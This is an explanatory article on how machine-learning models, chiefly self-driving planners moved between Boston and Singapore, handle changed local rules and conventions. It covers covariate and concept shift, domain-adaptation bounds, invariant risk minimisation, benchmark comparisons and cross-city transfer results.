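# When trained models meet different rules: distribution shift from local conventions

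## What changes when a trained system is moved to a place with other rules

A machine-learning model trained on data from one place learns that place's rules along with the task, and it may keep following them elsewhere. For example, a driving model trained on recordings from the United States, where traffic keeps right, may also drive on the right in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It may do this while still competently holding its lane, braking for pedestrians and stopping at red lights.

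A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A model that performs well despite such a shift shows out-of-distribution generalisation. The source setting is the place where the model was trained, and the target setting is the place it moves to. Moving a model usually changes a great deal besides the rules, such as lane widths and the weather. So when a moved model does badly, it takes some work to find out how much of the drop in performance comes from the changed rule.

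### How a model picks up a local rule

Training works by example. Each example pairs an input, written x, with the right answer, written y. For a driving model, x might be a camera image together with the car's speed, and y the path that a human driver took over the next few seconds. Training a model to copy recorded human actions like this is called behaviour cloning. The training program runs the model f on the examples, uses a loss function l to measure how far each output falls from the recorded answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the average:

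(1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the average loss on the training examples the empirical risk. It stands in for the expected loss over all the situations the model will meet, which is reasonable only if the examples come from the same distribution as those situations.

A model trained on American driving could learn either "keep right" or "keep to the side that the local law prescribes". The two rules give the same answer on all of a million American examples, so their average loss is identical and the training procedure does not favor the second. "Keep right" is also simpler, since it needs no information about where the car is. The same applies to anything else that never varies in the data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine.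 The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, the detector learned the texture, and in a real car it was useless. The story is an anecdote without names or figures, but the mechanism is general.

A convention is a rule or habit that works because others follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well. Keeping left is one of the clearest examples, because nothing in the physics of driving favours the left or the right. Nor does physics determine which of two cars should go first at a junction. Stopping distances, by contrast, grow with speed in every country, and a model that gets this wrong will crash wherever it trains.

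Some evidence comes from self-play, in which agents train by interacting with copies of themselves, without human recordings. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a self-play driving model on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. When a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning in 127 of 128 scenarios. The cars had also learned that one of them should let the other through, but not the human rule for which one. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The main-road car gave way in 59% of them, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few scenarios.

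Not every driving model may learn to keep to the side of the road used where it was trained. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) show a policy cloned from Singapore drivers keeping left in Boston until it meets another car head-on. But *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a self-play policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. *TerraZero* attributes this to training that varied the vehicles' motion characteristics and rewarded progress along whatever road the car was on, so the policy learned to follow the lanes. That rule holds in both countries, so the policy would not need to unlearn a side of the road. The cloned and self-play policies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

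### Law, custom, layout and appearance

Four things change with the place, and it helps to keep them apart.

A visitor can look up the written laws, such as which side of the road to drive on, the speed limit, and the hours when a bus lane is closed to cars. These laws can differ within one country. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained at San Francisco junctions would have trouble in New York City, which bans right turns on red.

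Unwritten custom is what drivers do in practice, whatever the code says. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver waiting to turn left goes first when the light turns green and the oncoming drivers let them cross. A car trained elsewhere repeatedly accelerates on green and then has to brake. Custom also covers how strictly people keep to the law. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is a set of 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in six countries. It treats a situation as locally distinctive if enforcement and compliance differ, even if the legality of the manoeuvre does not.

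Physical layout includes lane widths, junction shapes and roundabouts. A car can fail at a junction with an unfamiliar shape even when the rules are the same. Appearance includes everything that changes the image without changing the road, such as the look of signs and vehicles, the lettering, the vegetation and the light.

In practice, differences in appearance, law and custom overlap. The law sets which side of the road people drive on, but custom sustains it, and slip roads and sign positions are built around it. Signs involve both appearance and law. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, and a model that drives past one may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but not interpreted it as a stop sign. Not every local law is a convention in the strict sense. A ban on turning at red, for example, would protect some pedestrians even if only half the drivers obeyed it. This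 last distinction matters little for a moved model, because the right action has changed either way.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The distribution of examples is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input x occurs and P(y|x) is how probable each answer y is for a given input. Statisticians sort these changes by which of the two factors they affect.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. A self-driving car trained among Boston's brick buildings and snow encounters palm trees and tropical rain, but a red light ahead still means stop. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that must then apply the same labels to cartoons of them.

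Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, a car at a red light may turn right in San Francisco if the junction is clear, but in New York City it must wait. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region across the United States, so a translation system would need different words for the same drink in different places. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the shift as a change from p(x) p(y|x) to p(x) q(y|x), where only the second factor is replaced.

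Ma and colleagues also use the example of turning right on red, but they compare countries. The turn is generally prohibited in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and mostly permitted in China and the United States. The New York example isolates the difference in rules better, because the first three countries drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses the oncoming lanes and is a different manoeuvre.

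A real move that changes P(y|x) usually changes P(x) too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which tests methods for estimating how common each class is in new data, restricts its concept-shift experiments to cases where P(x) is constant. Otherwise, P(x), P(y) and both conditional distributions would all change between training and use, and the paper calls that problem "essentially unlearnable". A self-driving car shipped from Boston to Singapore faces roughly this problem, unless someone supplies information about what the two cities have in common.

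The definition of concept shift is also hard to apply because it compares the right answers for the *same* input, and no camera frame from Singapore will ever match one from Boston. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this with optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the smallest total distance between paired points. The method pairs source inputs with target inputs and measures how far the answers differ across the pairs. With some smoothing added, the result is unique even when the two sets of inputs do not coincide. The result still depends on how distance between inputs is defined. A distance that treats a street and its mirror image as close will give a different amount of concept shift from one that compares pixels.

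### When the place is hidden and when it shows

Whether a changed convention counts as concept shift depends on what the model has to go on. Write g for the place. The right answer given both the scene and the place, P(y|x, g), does not change when the car moves, because Singapore's rule held in Singapore all along. A model that has no access to g faces a mixture instead:

P(y|x) = Σ P(g|x) P(y|x, g), summed over the places g

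If a system is trained only in Boston, then P(g|x), the probability that scene x comes from place g, is 1 for Boston. Moving the system to Singapore makes it 1 for Singapore, and the correct answer for the same scene flips. This is concept shift. If g is added to the input, each pair (x, g) has one correct answer everywhere, and the move changes only how often each pair occurs, which is covariate shift.

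*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) described learning programs for this situation. It gives the example of "mild weather", which means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, so a learner that sees only the temperature will find the same reading under two labels. The programs tracked their own error rate, discarded old examples when it jumped, and in some versions stored old rules in case the old context came back. This works when the correct answer arrives straight after each guess, but a car on an unfamiliar street gets no such correction unless it has a near miss. Without correct answers, some changes are impossible to detect. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, every cat becomes a dog overnight but the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change by looking at them.

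Gathering data from many places does not by itself solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues call training across locations without location information "ill-posed", since near-identical junctions come with contradictory paths. The model's response to these conflicts depends on the loss function. Squared error is smallest at the average of the conflicting paths, which may run down the middle of the road if the data mixes driving on the left and on the right. Absolute error is smallest at the median, so the model follows the convention of whichever place supplied more examples. Zhu and colleagues address the problem by giving the model a region index along with the image, the speed and the navigation command.

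A label naming the place helps only if the model has learned what to do with it. If every training example is labelled "Boston", the model has learned nothing about what to do when the label reads "Singapore". A label may also be unnecessary, because the model can identify the country from number plates and shop signs. But it must also have learned which rules apply there, and it can fail at this even when it identifies the country correctly. Ma and colleagues asked a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, about school-warning signs. It correctly identified Japan, the United Kingdom, India and China from the street scenes, but then defaulted to a generic yellow-diamond sign, which was wrong for three of the four.

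### Measuring what the move costs

Zero-shot transfer means using a model in the target setting with no further training there. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of new data. For a car moved to a new place, that is data from the new place. The transfer gap is the difference in the model's performance between the source and target settings.

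In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) measure the gap by dividing a model's error in the new city by its error in the home city. One of their Boston-trained models strayed from the human driver's path by an average of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, a ratio of 9.77. Part of that gap may arise because Singapore is harder to predict, as the same kind of model trained and tested there was off by 0.87 metres. The Boston-trained model's error in Singapore was about 6.7 times that of the local model, which is still very bad but about a third lower than the original ratio.

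Those figures come from an open-loop test, which compares a model's predictions with a recording of a human driving. The predictions don't affect the recorded car, so a mistake doesn't change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model controls the car, and a small drift to the left can put the car in a position the model's training never covered.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing is especially important for conventions. A predicted path that is 3.5 metres off may lie in the oncoming lane, or it may lie in the proper lane and end 3.5 metres too far along. An open-loop distance score treats these errors alike, but a closed-loop test with oncoming traffic distinguishes them if the traffic follows the local rule. That condition may not hold in the main evaluation by Wang and colleagues, where one policy controls every moving vehicle.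 If all the cars follow the same wrong convention, they can still share the road with little conflict.

### What theory, experiments and road reports can show

Theorists can prove that no method could achieve certain results without further assumptions, as in the cats and dogs example, and they can bound the error of a moved model when certain assumptions hold. Researchers have to take measurements to find out whether Boston and Singapore satisfy those assumptions.

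A controlled experiment can attribute a loss in performance to a rule if it changes only that rule. This is easier in a game or a text prompt than on a street, and most comparisons between cities don't do it. Naeinian and colleagues list traffic conventions, road topology, infrastructure and visual appearance among the things that change together in their tests. They also did not separate out weather, lighting or season, and each result rests on a single training run. Such a comparison can show that a model fails in a new city, and how badly, but not how much of the failure comes from the change in driving side.

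Reports on deployed systems cover real streets, including the customs that simulators leave out, but they are prone to selection effects. A company may map the new city, collect local recordings and retrain the model before it carries any passengers, and it has some control over what is published afterwards. A smooth launch is therefore weak evidence that the original model would have coped with the local rules. Unless someone has closely examined the cause of a crash, the report may not show whether the problem was a rule, a custom, a junction or a sign.

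## What theory says can and cannot carry over

Real cities differ in many ways at once, but a theorist can change only the rule and work out how much error that change alone must cause. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the standard result for this purpose, an upper limit on a model's error after it is moved to a new setting.

### A bound on the error in the target setting

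The result covers a model h that gives one of two answers to each input, such as "go" or "wait". Write ε_S(h) for the share of inputs that h gets wrong in the source setting, and ε_T(h) for the share it gets wrong in the target setting. For every model h in a chosen class, such as all neural networks of a certain design,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The source error, ε_S(h), is the part that developers routinely measure.

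The input distance, ½d, depends only on the inputs, so measuring it requires no right answers from the target setting. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree with each other in the source setting and how often they disagree in the target setting. It therefore lies between 0 and 1. A difference between two countries that no model in the class can pick up adds nothing to it. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better that classifier does, the larger the distance. With finite samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

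The combined error, λ, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model in the class can reach. It measures how well one model could serve both settings, even if nobody knows how to find that model.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that reaches λ. In the target setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. The definition of the distance implies that this rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source setting. In the source setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

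Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews of several kinds of product into positive and negative. Classifiers trained on products more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews, as the bound would suggest. They treated λ as negligible here, which seems fair, since words that praise a book usually also praise a saucepan. They say they did not estimate λ because that would take correct answers from the target setting, and anyone with enough of those could train a model there directly.

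### Two countries that disagree on one situation in five

A changed convention makes λ large. Suppose drivers in two countries meet the same situations equally often, and the right answer is the same in 80% of them and opposite in the other 20%. A model that is perfect in the first country is then wrong in 20% of situations in the second.

The terms of the bound are easy to work out:

- The source error is 0, because the model is perfect at home.
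- The input distance is 0, because the inputs are identical and any two models disagree equally often in both countries.
- The combined error is 0.20. In each disputed situation a model gives one answer, which is wrong in one country and right in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.20, and a model that gets the shared 80% right reaches that figure.

So the bound is 0.20 ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.20, which holds with equality. All the loss comes from the changed rule, and a developer who compared only the inputs would find no difference between the countries.

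The 0.20 limit applies only to models that give the same answers in both countries, so a model trained in the second country could still be perfect there. The limit also counts all errors equally. A 20% error rate is catastrophic if the disputed situations include which side to take when another car approaches, but a nuisance if they only concern who leaves a car park first.

Pooling data from both countries does not solve the problem. If 90% of the examples come from the first country, the best model on the pooled data gets only 2% of the pooled examples wrong, but it still gets 20% of situations wrong in the second country. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a starker example, in which one model errs on 30% of inputs in every setting, while a second makes no errors in half of the settings and errs on 50% of inputs in the rest. Ordinary training picks the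 second model because its average error is lower, at 25%.

Labelled examples from the target setting help, and Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much a developer who has them should still rely on the source data. Their bound has a threshold at about C/A² labelled target examples, where C measures the complexity of the model class and A is the input distance plus λ. Above the threshold, it is best to ignore the source data. With C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those in their review experiment, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. With the same C and the A of 0.20 from the two-country example, it would be about 40,000. The source data stay useful for longer in that example because the countries agree on most situations. These numbers come from a bound rather than from measured error, so they are at best a rough guide to how much local data a car would need.

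### Reweighting and unlabelled data

When only the inputs change, there is a well-known repair. Suppose it rains in 5% of the source recordings but 30% of the time in the target city. The developer can count each rainy example six times and each dry one about 0.74 times, so that the training data have the target city's weather. In general the weight is P_T(x)/P_S(x), the frequency of the input in the target setting divided by its frequency in the source setting. The average weighted loss over the source data then equals

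Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] · P_S(y|x) · l(f(x), y) = Σ P_T(x) · P_S(y|x) · l(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, P_S(y|x) and P_T(y|x) are the same, so this is the expected loss in the target setting, which the developer wanted to minimise.

In the two-country example, the inputs already match, so every weight is 1 and reweighting doesn't change the training data. The formula still contains P_S(y|x), the first country's rule, and no choice of weights turns it into the second country's rule. If the disputed situations were twice as common in the second country, reweighting could even make things worse, because it would double the emphasis on learning answers that are wrong there.

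Even under covariate shift, reweighting the source data cannot correct for situations that never occur in it, because there are no examples to weight. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that covariate shift alone is not enough to guarantee success without labelled target data. The learner also needs the two sets of inputs to be similar and some model in the class to do well in both settings. They describe pairs of tasks that look the same from the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

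In the two-country example, even a large collection of unlabelled recordings from the second country could not reveal the changed rule. Imagine two versions of the second country, one that shares all of the first country's rules and one that reverses 20% of them. Unlabelled data from the two versions have the same distribution, so no learning method can distinguish them. Any model's error rates in the two versions add up to at least 20%, so the model must get at least 10% of situations wrong in at least one version. A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect the change either.

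Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove that unlabelled target data can help, but only under strong assumptions about how source and target are related. People often use such data to train a model whose internal features have the same distribution in source and target. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample showing that matched features and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error. The two-country example is another, since its inputs already match perfectly and its source error is 0.

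Real roads are easier than this in one respect, because other drivers follow the local convention. Even an unlabeled recording of a Singapore street shows cars keeping left. The inputs from the two countries therefore differ in a way that carries information about the rule, though whether a model can use that information depends on its training.

### What a cue to the country changes

Suppose the input now includes a cue to the country, such as a flag on the dashboard. A single model can then apply each country's rules when the input includes that country's flag. Its error is 0 in both countries, so λ drops from 0.20 to 0 and the floor disappears.

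The bound is no more reassuring, however, because the input distance rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. For example, a model that always answers "wait" and one that answers "go" whenever it receives the second flag never disagree in the first country and always disagree in the second. The bound is then ε_T(h) ≤ 0 + 1 + 0, which is true of any model.

If every training example carries the first flag, training does not determine what the model does with the second. Three models can all make no errors in the first country and still perform differently in the second. A model that ignores the flag errs on 20% of situations there, while one that switches to the right rules errs on none. A model that reverses its answers in the shared 80% of situations and keeps them in the disputed 20% errs on every situation.

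D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well in the source setting but differ widely in the target setting. Without the flag, every model that is perfect in the source setting has an error of exactly 20% in the target setting. With the flag, the target error can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and no test in the source setting will narrow that range. Even a network's random starting values could then affect how it behaves in the target setting. This is a good reason to be wary of transfer results based on one training run per model, such as those of Naeinian and colleagues.

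The cue becomes useful once the training data include both countries. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how much accuracy it can add. "Posterior drift" is the paper's term for concept shift across several settings, where the best answers to the same input differ. The paper compares the best possible model that receives only x with the best possible one that also receives some information about the setting. The gain in accuracy is at most the probability that the two models disagree. It is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by how much more likely the informed model's answer is than the runner-up.

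If the two countries supply equal amounts of data, the best model without a flag gets half of the disputed 20% of cases wrong, for an average error of 10%. The best model with a flag makes no errors. The two models disagree 10% of the time, and the model with the flag always predicts with certainty, so the upper and lower limits are both 0.10. If the countries agreed on everything, the two models would never disagree and the flag would not reduce the error.

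### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Many researchers instead use training data from several settings to look for whatever stays the same across them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method of this kind, usually called IRM. Its opening example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable.

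IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It then solves this problem:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the training settings e, where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of those settings

Here R_e is the expected loss in setting e. The condition rules out features whose relation to the answer varies, because the best classifier would then differ between settings. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM multiplies the model's output by a dummy number fixed at 1 and adds a penalty based on how quickly each setting's loss would change if that number moved. If moving the number would lower the loss in a setting, the model is not yet optimal there.

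Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. The task is to predict Y. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every setting. A regression on both gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in X₁ and Y. That coefficient is 0.91 when σ² = 10 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. Ordinary training would rely heavily on X₂ and would fail badly in a new setting where something else had set X₂ to a million. IRM should drop X₂ because its coefficient varies between settings, and keep only X₁.

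For linear models, the guarantee requires the number of training settings to grow roughly in line with the number of input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, though they expected that two settings would often be enough in practice. The guarantee also requires the average answer given its causes to stay the same in the new setting, though almost anything else may change. This second condition matters more for a moved car. The paper notes that arbitrary changes to the rule that produces the answer would make prediction impossible. A changed convention changes that rule, so it falls outside the guarantee.

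Suppose IRM has data from both countries but no flag, and the disputed situations call for "go" and "wait" equally often. A representation could keep the shared 80% of situations distinct and lump all the disputed ones together. This satisfies IRM's condition, because "go" is correct for half of the lumped situations in both countries. But the classifier can then only guess in those situations, so it gets 10% of all situations wrong in each country. IRM has discarded the convention because it varied, even though a driver in either country needs to know it.

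"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) includes a test on handwritten digits called Colored MNIST. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training setting and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test setting. A model that relies on colour is therefore right about 10% of the time in the test. A model that ignores colour and reads the shape can reach 75%, which is the result IRM aims for. But a model that knew the colours had reversed could reach 90% by reading them the other way round.

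Some conventions have a stable rule underneath. "Drive in the direction of the lane" is correct in both Boston and Singapore, and a method that looks for invariance could keep it while dropping "keep right". A flag in the input that marks the country also removes the need to guess which rule applies. If the representation keeps the flag, no feature value occurs in both countries, so the invariance condition has nothing to compare and holds trivially. But it would then also hold for unreliable relations, such as the one between cows and grass.

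### Whether invariance methods beat ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the comparison that most later work refers to. It introduces DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each with several settings. For example, the dataset PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The test is to train on all the settings but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training on the pooled data with eight alternatives, including IRM, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

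"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ordinary training with IRM and other methods. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2% when each method's hyperparameters (the settings a developer fixes before training) were chosen using held-out data from the training settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the hyperparameters were chosen. The paper does not claim that the alternatives could never help. Its explanation is partly that earlier papers had compared new methods with weak baselines, and that a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training images closed the gap.

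Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which an image's correct label depends on the setting. The averages obscure the result for this dataset. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Data for choosing hyperparameters | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training settings | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
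| Each training setting left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Labelled examples from the test setting | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM has an advantage of almost 12 points on Colored MNIST, but only when labelled examples from the test setting are used to choose the hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider that a valid way to benchmark. The result fits the earlier argument about unlabelled data, since a developer needs some evidence that the relation has changed. A developer with labelled examples from the new country could also use them for fine-tuning.

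*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) concluded on theoretical grounds that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM" (empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training). Zhu, Deng and colleagues quote this conclusion, along with a 2025 result from Teterwak and colleagues, who found that a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed.

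Results from 2026 are a little more favourable to the newer methods, though not to IRM. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method in its comparison. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares methods with the image-processing part of the network frozen, so that only the training objective differs. Ordinary training and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper reports average gains of roughly 2 to 4 points for its own method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that comparing methods only by their average performance can mislead, even though its own method beats most of the baselines on that measure.

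For studying how models handle different conventions, the choice of datasets matters more than a few points of accuracy. In PACS, a horse has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so one model can be right in every setting. Zhu, Deng and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary training is so hard to beat on the usual benchmarks. A method could score best on all of these benchmarks and still have no way to handle a reversed rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic test.

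Zhu, Deng and colleagues tried a task where the right answers do differ. In their data, 1,481 people rated 59,235 sentences from very negative to very positive, often disagreeing about the same sentence. The model had to predict a particular person's rating. Ordinary training reached 49.1% and IRM 48.1%. Adding the rater's profile to the input, including age and the region where they grew up, raised ordinary training to 90.5%.

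That jump is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is surprisingly large. Another method that also used the profiles reached only 54.2%, and it would be odd if such profiles settled almost every disagreement about tone. A second experiment, on Amazon star ratings, found a much smaller effect. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% when the model was also given 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. This does show how unlabelled data might help after all. The model had trained on over a thousand reviewers, so it could learn how writing style relates to generosity and apply that to somebody new. A driving model would need training data from many countries to learn in the same way how the look of a street relates to its rules. On PACS, where the rules do not differ, adding a description of the image style made no difference to the largest version of CLIP, a widely used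 image model, and helped smaller versions of the models tested by up to about 1.6 points.

### How small errors grow in closed loop

So far the inputs have been fixed in advance, but in a closed loop they depend on what the car has just done. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how this affects behaviour cloning. Suppose a model copies an expert and, in the kinds of situations the expert meets, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. It will make about Tε mistakes over T steps of a recording, but can make as many as T²ε when it is in control.

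The extra factor of T appears because a mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went. The training data contain no examples of what to do there, so in the worst case every later step is wrong too. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the model would make 0.1 mistakes on average when tested on a recording of the expert's drive. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 5. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises it to about 19, almost four times as many. A model that can recover from a small drift will do much better than this.

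A changed convention raises the model's initial error rate, from 0.1% to 20% of situations in the two-country example, and these errors are systematic. If a drive consists of ten independent situations, the chance that the two countries' rules agree in all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After the first error, the car may be facing oncoming traffic, which would be rare in recordings of competent drivers from either country. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not directly cover this case because it compares two fixed sets of inputs. In a closed loop, the target inputs depend on the model, so a developer cannot measure the input distance in advance from recordings of local drivers.

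Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several episodes of interaction, so that it gets examples from the situations its own actions lead to. They tested this on a 3D racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. For a car in a new country, the expert would have to follow the local rules. Corrections from a driver who follows the source country's rules would teach the car to return to the wrong side of the road.

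## Driving models trained in one city and tested in another

Naeinian and colleagues measured a nearly tenfold rise in error when a planner trained in Boston drove in Singapore. Changing sides of the road may not fully explain that rise. Other researchers have moved planners between the same two cities and found much smaller drops in performance, and some moves between cities that both drive on the right also cause large drops.

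### From Boston to Singapore and back

The data come from nuScenes, a public collection of short drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Boston has 390 training scenes and 77 test scenes, while Singapore has 310 training scenes and 73 test scenes. The training scenes total only 2.12 hours for Boston and 1.68 hours for Singapore.

Naeinian and colleagues trained a planner called LAW in one city and tested it in both. LAW uses camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Its backbone turns the images into numerical features, which the rest of the network turns into a path. The standard backbone, a Swin Transformer, had already learned to classify ordinary labelled photographs.

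The displacement error is the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of predicted paths on which the car would hit another road user.

| Trained in | Tested in | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
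| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

Testing a Boston-trained planner in Singapore multiplied the displacement error by 9.77 and the collision rate by 19.34 (the figure in the paper's table; its abstract has 19.43). In the other direction, the ratios were only 1.28 and 1.07. The same planner trained on both cities had an error of 0.69 metres on the combined test, so one model can do well in both places despite their different rules.

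### What the lopsided loss implies

Naeinian and colleagues connect the asymmetry to driving side, since models trained on right-hand traffic degraded more in Singapore. But driving side alone cannot explain why one model degraded so much more than the other. If Singapore were an exact mirror image of Boston, moving a model from Boston to Singapore would be the mirror image of moving one from Singapore to Boston, and the two should degrade by about the same amount.

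Part of the difference arises because the two ratios divide by different home errors. Dividing by the local model's error instead lowers the ratio for Singapore to 6.7 and raises the one for Boston to 1.85. The Singapore ratio is then still 3.6 times the Boston ratio, down from 7.6 times.

A model trained in another city does 4.99 metres worse than the local model in Singapore and 0.51 metres worse in Boston. If the effects of the different changes simply added up, and none of the other changes reduced the loss, the change in which side of the road cars drive on could account for at most 0.51 metres, about a tenth of the loss in Singapore.

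Changing the side of the road may not affect performance equally in both cities. A habit of keeping right may do no harm on a one-way street but could be fatal on a narrow two-way street. If one city's test scenes contained more narrow two-way streets, the same rule change would reduce performance more there. So the asymmetry shows that the changed side cannot be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the change is harmless.

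The Boston model's error in Singapore was 3.55 metres at one second, 5.88 at two and 8.14 at three. This pattern also suggests a misjudged speed more than a move toward the wrong lane. A misjudged speed adds a similar distance every second. A car heading for the wrong lane would have to move sideways by a full lane in the first second to be 3.55 metres off, and its error should level off once it reached that lane. This is only an inference from averages, since the paper does not separate sideways errors from errors along the road.

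### Other backbones and a reversed asymmetry

Naeinian and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether a different backbone would transfer better. They tried self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. One method, MAE, hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. Another, I-JEPA, trains it to predict the features of the hidden parts instead of the pixels. They also tried a third method, DINOv2, and varied the image shape and pretraining data, comparing 19 backbone set-ups in all.

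The best-known result comes from an I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes. Its error rose only from 0.79 metres in Boston to 0.95 in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, and its collision rate fell from 0.65% to 0.49%. There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- With the same backbone, the planner trained in Singapore was off by 2.50 metres at home and 3.50 in Boston. The ratio of 1.40 looks mild, but the planner is bad in both cities.
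- The pretraining images probably included the test city. nuScenes consists of Boston and Singapore, and the paper mentions no city held out of pretraining. The planner had no human paths from Singapore to copy, but its backbone had probably already learned from Singapore's streets.
- The paper's supplement gives this planner's Boston error as 1.38 metres, against 0.79 in the main table. With the supplement's figure, the planner would do better in Singapore than at home.

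A model can also get a good ratio because it performs poorly even in the city where it was trained. One DINOv2 planner trained in Singapore had an error of 3.69 metres there and 3.80 metres in Boston, an almost perfect ratio of 1.03. Of the 19 set-ups, 13 had an error above 2 metres when trained and tested in Singapore.

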